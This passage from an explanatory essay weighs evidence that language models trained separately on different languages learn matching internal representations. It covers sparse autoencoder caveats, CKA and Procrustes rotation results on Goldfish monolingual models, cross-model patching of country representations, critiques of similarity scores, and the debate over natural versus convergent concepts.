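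Few studies measure how much these choices matter. Karne varied the dictionary size and the number of active features for Gemma-3-27B, and reports that the overall pattern of overlap held. This is reassuring, but the overlap could stay the same even if some entries merged while others split. The threshold for counting a feature as active is another source of variation. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes autoencoders that were trained with 64 active features per token but have about 140 active when used, because the final thresholds are looser. It warns that its split between universal and language-specific features depends on this setting.

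Bogdanov and Huang provide the clearest evidence that the tool affects the measurements. They changed the autoencoder's training objective but kept its dictionary size and the language models the same. The new objective rewarded the autoencoder for using similar features to represent solutions to the same problem. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, measured sharing rose from 15% to 40%, and swapping a shared feature between languages became about half as disruptive. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, sharing rose from 5.5% to 10.5%, but swapping became twice as disruptive. Across all five models, the new objective made swaps less disruptive in only 39 of 78 layers.

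Steering experiments don't fully solve the problem. Suppose two languages use separate directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a dictionary entry lies midway between them. Pushing the model along that entry moves each language's feature by 95% of the intended amount, so the translation experiment would have produced almost the same results with two such directions as with one.

Researchers could run a simpler test without a dictionary. For each language, they could subtract the average activation for singular sentences from the average for plural ones, then compare the resulting directions. The cosine between them would be 0 for the English and French plurals in the opening example and 1 for a fully shared direction. Sampling noise would lower the cosine, so they should also compare two separate samples of English. If the two English samples gave a cosine of 0.9, a cosine of 0.85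 between English and French would indicate almost complete sharing. A cosine of 0.3 would mean that most of what distinguishes plurals in one language lies along a different direction in the other, even if an autoencoder uses the same entry for both.

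## Models trained separately on different languages

A model trained only on German has no English features to merge with its German ones. If it still represents sentences in much the same way as a model trained only on English, merging features to save space can't explain the match. Pooling can't explain it either, because the German model learns nothing from English text. The natural-latent account predicts a match, provided that both languages describe a common world and the map between the models is linear.

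The first signs that models trained separately on different languages learn matching representations came from word vectors. Zhou and colleagues recount that, from 2013 onwards, researchers learned these vectors separately for each language and found that a rotation could often line up one language's vectors with another's. Rotations usually did this better than less constrained linear maps, and some methods found the rotation without any translated text.

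*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) extended the finding to BERT models each trained on a single language. A rotation aligned their vectors for isolated words, words in context and whole sentences. The paper also measured similarity for English paired with French, German, Russian, Chinese and English translated back from French. Bilingual models scored only slightly higher than pairs of monolingual ones, and untrained models scored lowest. Joint training therefore seems to add little similarity, but the measure ignores rotations, so it can't show whether the models share features in the strict sense.

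### Measuring the match

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments use Goldfish, a family of small monolingual models that predict the next token. They compared nine languages, which gives 36 pairs. Each model has its own vocabulary, parameters and training text, and the main versions have 125 million parameters and about 1,000 MB of text. To check for stray English, they ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. It labelled at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora as English.

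They measured similarity with linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table with one row for each English sentence and one column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for the German translations. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

Each entry of XᵀY pairs one English neuron with one German neuron and sums the products of their values over all the sentences. The bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We get the same result if we list, for each model, how similar its vectors are for every pair of sentences, then take the cosine between the two lists. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change these similarities, so it doesn't change CKA.

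Suppose each model has one neuron, with values of 1, 0 and −1 for three sentences and the same values for their translations. XᵀY is then 2, as are XᵀX and YᵀY, and CKA is 2² / (2 × 2) = 1. If we shuffle the translations so that their values are 1, −1 and 0, XᵀY falls to 1 and CKA to 0.25. The average over all six possible orders is 0.5, so a score well above zero can arise by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared each score with one for shuffled translations:

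| Models | Vectors compared | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 36 pairs | Sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish, 36 pairs | Individual words | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five models of about 1 billion parameters, 10 pairs | Sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

These are averages for the last layer on one collection of translated sentences, and three other collections gave similar results. The paper's pair-by-pair scores for the first row average about 0.80 and 0.23, so the gap is slightly smaller than the one shown. Zhou and colleagues also found a gap of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 when they paired English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic.

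The five larger models come from different research groups and cover English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, so the match doesn't depend on the design of the Goldfish family. The researchers stopped at about 1 billion parameters because most larger models described as monolingual were also trained on some text in other languages. They expect the pattern to continue at 7 billion parameters and above but haven't tested it.

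Word vectors match much less well than sentence vectors, which is a reason for caution because a feature such as "earthquake" is closer to a word than to a whole sentence. Model design also matters more in the middle layers. When the researchers compared Goldfish models with others of similar size, even in the same language, similarity was high in the first and last layers but dipped in between. Most of the sharing in multilingual models appears in these middle layers.

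### One rotation for every sentence

CKA indicates that two sets of vectors could match after a rotation, but it doesn't find the rotation. For that, Zhou and colleagues used a standard method called Procrustes, which looks for the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²

while preserving all lengths and angles. There is an exact solution. Any table can be split into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Splitting XᵀY in this way gives XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and dropping the stretch Σ leaves the answer, W = UVᵀ.

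For example, suppose two English sentences have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their German translations have (0, 1) and (−2, 0). XᵀY then has the rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0). Without the stretches of 1 and 4, its rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. Applying this turn to the English vectors gives the German vectors exactly.

The researchers fitted a rotation for each language pair on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 88.7% of the test sentences, the nearest vector in the other language was the correct translation, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. An unrestricted linear map and a small neural network both came closer to the target vectors on average, but with them the nearest vector was the correct translation only about 81% of the time. This is probably because a rotation preserves the angles between sentence vectors, and retrieval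 depends on those angles.

The translated sentences used to fit the rotation tell the method which vectors should match, but the test uses different sentences, and neither language model trained on these pairs. If the two geometries were unrelated, a rotation that aligned the first 4,000 sentences would be of little use for the next 1,000, so the test is not circular. Needing translations is more of a practical limitation, since small languages have few of them.

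The fit is also far from exact. In the eighth layer, where retrieval is close to its best, the error left by the rotation is 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. If the rotated and target vectors have the same overall size, the typical cosine between them is only about 0.57 to 0.69. Retrieval can still succeed because most of the error lies outside the few dozen directions in which the target model's vectors vary most. Rare concepts could easily lie in the other directions, where the match is poor.

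Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found a much weaker match. They fitted rotations between English, French and Chinese BERT models on half of the sentences in *The Little Prince*. On the other half, the rotated and target vectors had an average correlation only 0.115 above that of untrained models. With 825 sentences from one book, the rotations may have been poorly determined. If the vectors have 768 dimensions, as in the standard BERT, each rotation has about 295,000 adjustable numbers (768 × 767 / 2). The two results also use different measures, and picking the right translation out of 1,000 candidates doesn't require a high correlation.

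### Moving a country between models

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one model can use the other's vectors. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its internal state at the word "France". They then gave the German model the equivalent German prompt about another country. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the German model's state at the country's name with the rotated English state. If the German model can use that state, "Paris" should become more likely.

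Thirty countries gave 870 combinations for each of five target languages. The English state made the corresponding capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. When the replacement came from the target model itself, the figure was 76% to 98%, which is a rough ceiling. Random vectors with the same average and spread succeeded about half the time, and English states without the rotation did worse. The researchers fitted the rotation on whole sentences, so it carried over to a different task and a different position in the text.

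Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction to the English model's answer, but they count a trial as a success if that answer becomes any more likely, even if the German model doesn't switch to it. The percentages for the rotation use this looser test. They applied a stricter test to the unrestricted linear map, requiring the new capital's likelihood to rise more than the original's. That map failed because it made both capitals more likely and often favoured the original.

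For each target language, they also picked the starting layer that gave the best result. With a fixed starting layer, success from English to German was 80% instead of 85%. Six other kinds of fact gave mixed results at this layer. For continents, the rotated state succeeded in 53% of cases and random vectors in 5%. For inventors, the rotated state succeeded more often than the German model's own state (70% against 55%), but the difference is probably noise because there were only 56 cases.

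Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is better evidence than a similarity score, because the English model's state for a country tends to shift the German model's output towards the right capital.

### Can similarity scores be trusted?

The Platonic representation hypothesis says that neural networks converge on a common model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways similarity scores can rise without a better match. First, the CKA that unrelated vectors reach by chance increases with the ratio of neurons to sentences, so wider models can score higher. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score, which tends to be higher for deeper models because they have more pairs of layers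 to choose from.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs many times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if this is negative. For pairs of image and text models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry.

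Most of the match between monolingual models remains after this correction. Replacing τ with the shuffled score gives a Goldfish sentence score of (0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the larger models and 0.36 for individual words. These scores all come from the last layer, so the depth problem doesn't affect them. A milder form of it affects the patching experiment, where the researchers could choose among eight starting layers.

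Shi, Han and colleagues dispute part of the criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They show that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove the trend between model size and similarity. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between the two from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the correction did not change the direction of CKA's trend with size. It is therefore still unclear whether larger models converge on the same overall geometry.

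Another weakness of retrieval is that it's easier when there are few alternatives. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the ten nearest neighbours of an image with those of its caption. The two lists overlapped by 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 image–caption pairs, but by only 0.8% in one of 15 million. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change in scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024. The overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

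In the Goldfish experiment, retrieval fell from 88.7% to 77.5% when the pool grew from about 1,000 sentences to about 5,000. The overlap between languages might weaken less as the pool grows than the overlap between images and captions, because a translation preserves far more of a sentence than a caption does of an image. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. But 5,000 sentences are too few to tell whether an English and a German model agree on fine distinctions, such as which of many earthquake reports are most alike.

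Another problem is that comparing with shuffled sentences doesn't rule out surface statistics as an explanation for the gap. Zhou and colleagues argue that it does, because the shuffled test uses the same sentences, but shuffling also separates translations that match on the surface. A long English sentence usually has a long German translation with the same digits and many of the same names. A comparison with untrained models, like those in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* and in Zada and colleagues' experiment, would reveal some of this effect.

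Matching individual features would be more informative. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose to train sparse autoencoders on Goldfish models and pair features that respond to the same translated sentences, but their workshop paper has no results. They expect to find universal features for things like punctuation, numerals and brackets. If those account for most of the matches, the result would provide little evidence about whether the models share concepts such as "earthquake".

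### Compression within one language

A monolingual model still has to compress the language it learns. If English text carries about one bit of new information per character, 1,000 MB of it contains about a billion bits. A model with 125 million parameters would need to store 8 bits per parameter to memorise it, which is probably more than it can hold. The model therefore has to keep the regularities that help most with prediction and drop much of the rest. A German model has to do the same, and if German and English texts have similar regularities, compressing them could give the two models similar geometry.

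Because the models were trained separately, competition between languages for room can't explain the match, but limited room within each model could still be a cause. Similarity rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. Between 10 and 100 MB, the models also grew from 39 to 125 million parameters, so that step mixes the effects of data and size. Model size stayed fixed in the other two steps, but giving the same model more text both improves its predictions and increases the pressure on its capacity. The rise in similarity could therefore come from better predictions, which would fit the natural-latent account, or from capacity pressure, which would fit the compression account.

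Training wider monolingual models on the same text, as suggested earlier for multilingual ones, would separate these explanations. If the wider models were less similar across languages but predicted equally well, compression within each language would be the better explanation. Zhou and colleagues say that alignment strengthens with model scale, but their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models with about 1 billion parameters matched slightly less well than the Goldfish models, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

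Models are also more similar when their languages are more alike. Across the 36 Goldfish pairs, the correlation between model similarity and difference in syntax was −0.60, which corresponds to about 36% of the variation in similarity. Similarity was also higher when both models predicted their languages well, with a correlation of −0.44 between similarity and prediction error. The 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so they aren't independent, and these correlations are less certain than they would be with 36 independent pairs.

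If the match came entirely from facts about the world, syntax should make little difference to it. CKA therefore probably measures grammatical form in part, which isn't surprising when the vectors represent whole sentences. But languages with similar syntax are often related and spoken near one another, and their speakers may write about more of the same things. Thompson and colleagues found that word meanings align better between similar cultures. The Goldfish results can't separate the effect of syntax from these other influences.

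### Natural concepts or similar learners

Two models might also converge because they are similar learners, whether or not their concepts are natural. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay, compares this to the way sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. Both needed to move quickly through water, but their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, live in the same water and look very different. The essay argues that learners likewise form similar abstractions when they face similar pressures and data, and that the similarity may disappear when those change.

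Its main example is image recognition. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label one a toaster. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers at several resolutions are much closer to human judgment, and the changes that make them err tend to make sense to people too. The agreement between people and classifiers therefore depends partly on how the classifiers are designed.

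This reading fits Zhou and colleagues' models well. All of them are transformers, the standard design for language models, and all learned by gradient descent to predict the next token in human-written text. The five larger ones vary this design only slightly. A match between them is therefore weak evidence that a very different kind of learner, or one trained on something other than human writing, would form the same concepts.

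The best reply comes from a commenter on the essay, who argues that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that these are close to universal. If almost any learner under those two pressures would arrive at a concept, there may be little difference between calling it convergent and calling it natural. The commenter also complains that the essay doesn't clearly explain how convergent and natural concepts differ. But the reply applies only to concepts that need no other shared pressures, and experiments on such similar models can't identify which concepts those are. Under this reply, efficiency is also one of the causes of convergence, so compression has a role in producing natural concepts.

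Human brains differ from language models more than the models differ from each other. Zada and colleagues used brain scans of English, French and Chinese speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. They fitted a mapping that predicted one group's brain activity from the vectors of the model for that language. The same mapping also worked for the other two groups, though slightly less well. The speakers' brains and the models therefore seem to share some structure across languages. But people wrote the text that the models learned from, so we can't tell from this whether a learner with no connection to human culture would develop the same structure.

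The dispute matters less than it first appears for explaining why languages share features, because the variable that texts in two languages share can be a human invention, as the calendar example showed. The rival reading could weaken the claim that any good predictor would form these concepts, but it weakens the claim that models of two human languages will form them much less.

### From two models to one

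Suppose an engineer puts the English and German Goldfish models side by side in one network, with a switch that sends each text to the half trained on its language. This network predicts both languages exactly as well as the original models. Its halves have the same CKA as the separate models, and the same rotation can map a country's representation from one half to the other. But the network has no shared features, because it has two copies of every concept that both models represent, on different neurons. Everything Zhou and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a bilingual model that keeps its languages completely separate.

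In preliminary experiments, Zhou and colleagues joined two Goldfish models into a bilingual system whose performance approached that of a jointly trained one. Training alone can also produce something similar, as when Gaber and colleagues' models learned separate but alignable versions of two cloned languages.

The match supports an assumption that both accounts need, that the languages have a lot of structure in common. It also suggests that sharing could save many parameters. A rotation has 295,000 adjustable parameters, about 0.24% of the total in a 125-million-parameter model. A joint model could in principle keep one set of concepts and use relatively few extra parameters to convert German into and out of it. The real saving would be smaller, because each language also needs its own vocabulary and grammar, and because the rotation leaves so much error.

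Zhou and colleagues suggest that multilingual models share representations partly because they are trained jointly and partly because the representations would have converged anyway, and they consider this convergence substantial. Convergence is a plausible explanation for the shape of the geometry. But two monolingual models have arbitrary orientations, and nothing in their separate training makes the German direction for "small" point the same way as the English one. In a joint model, something else has to align the two directions, such as shared tokens, the reuse of existing features or limited capacity.
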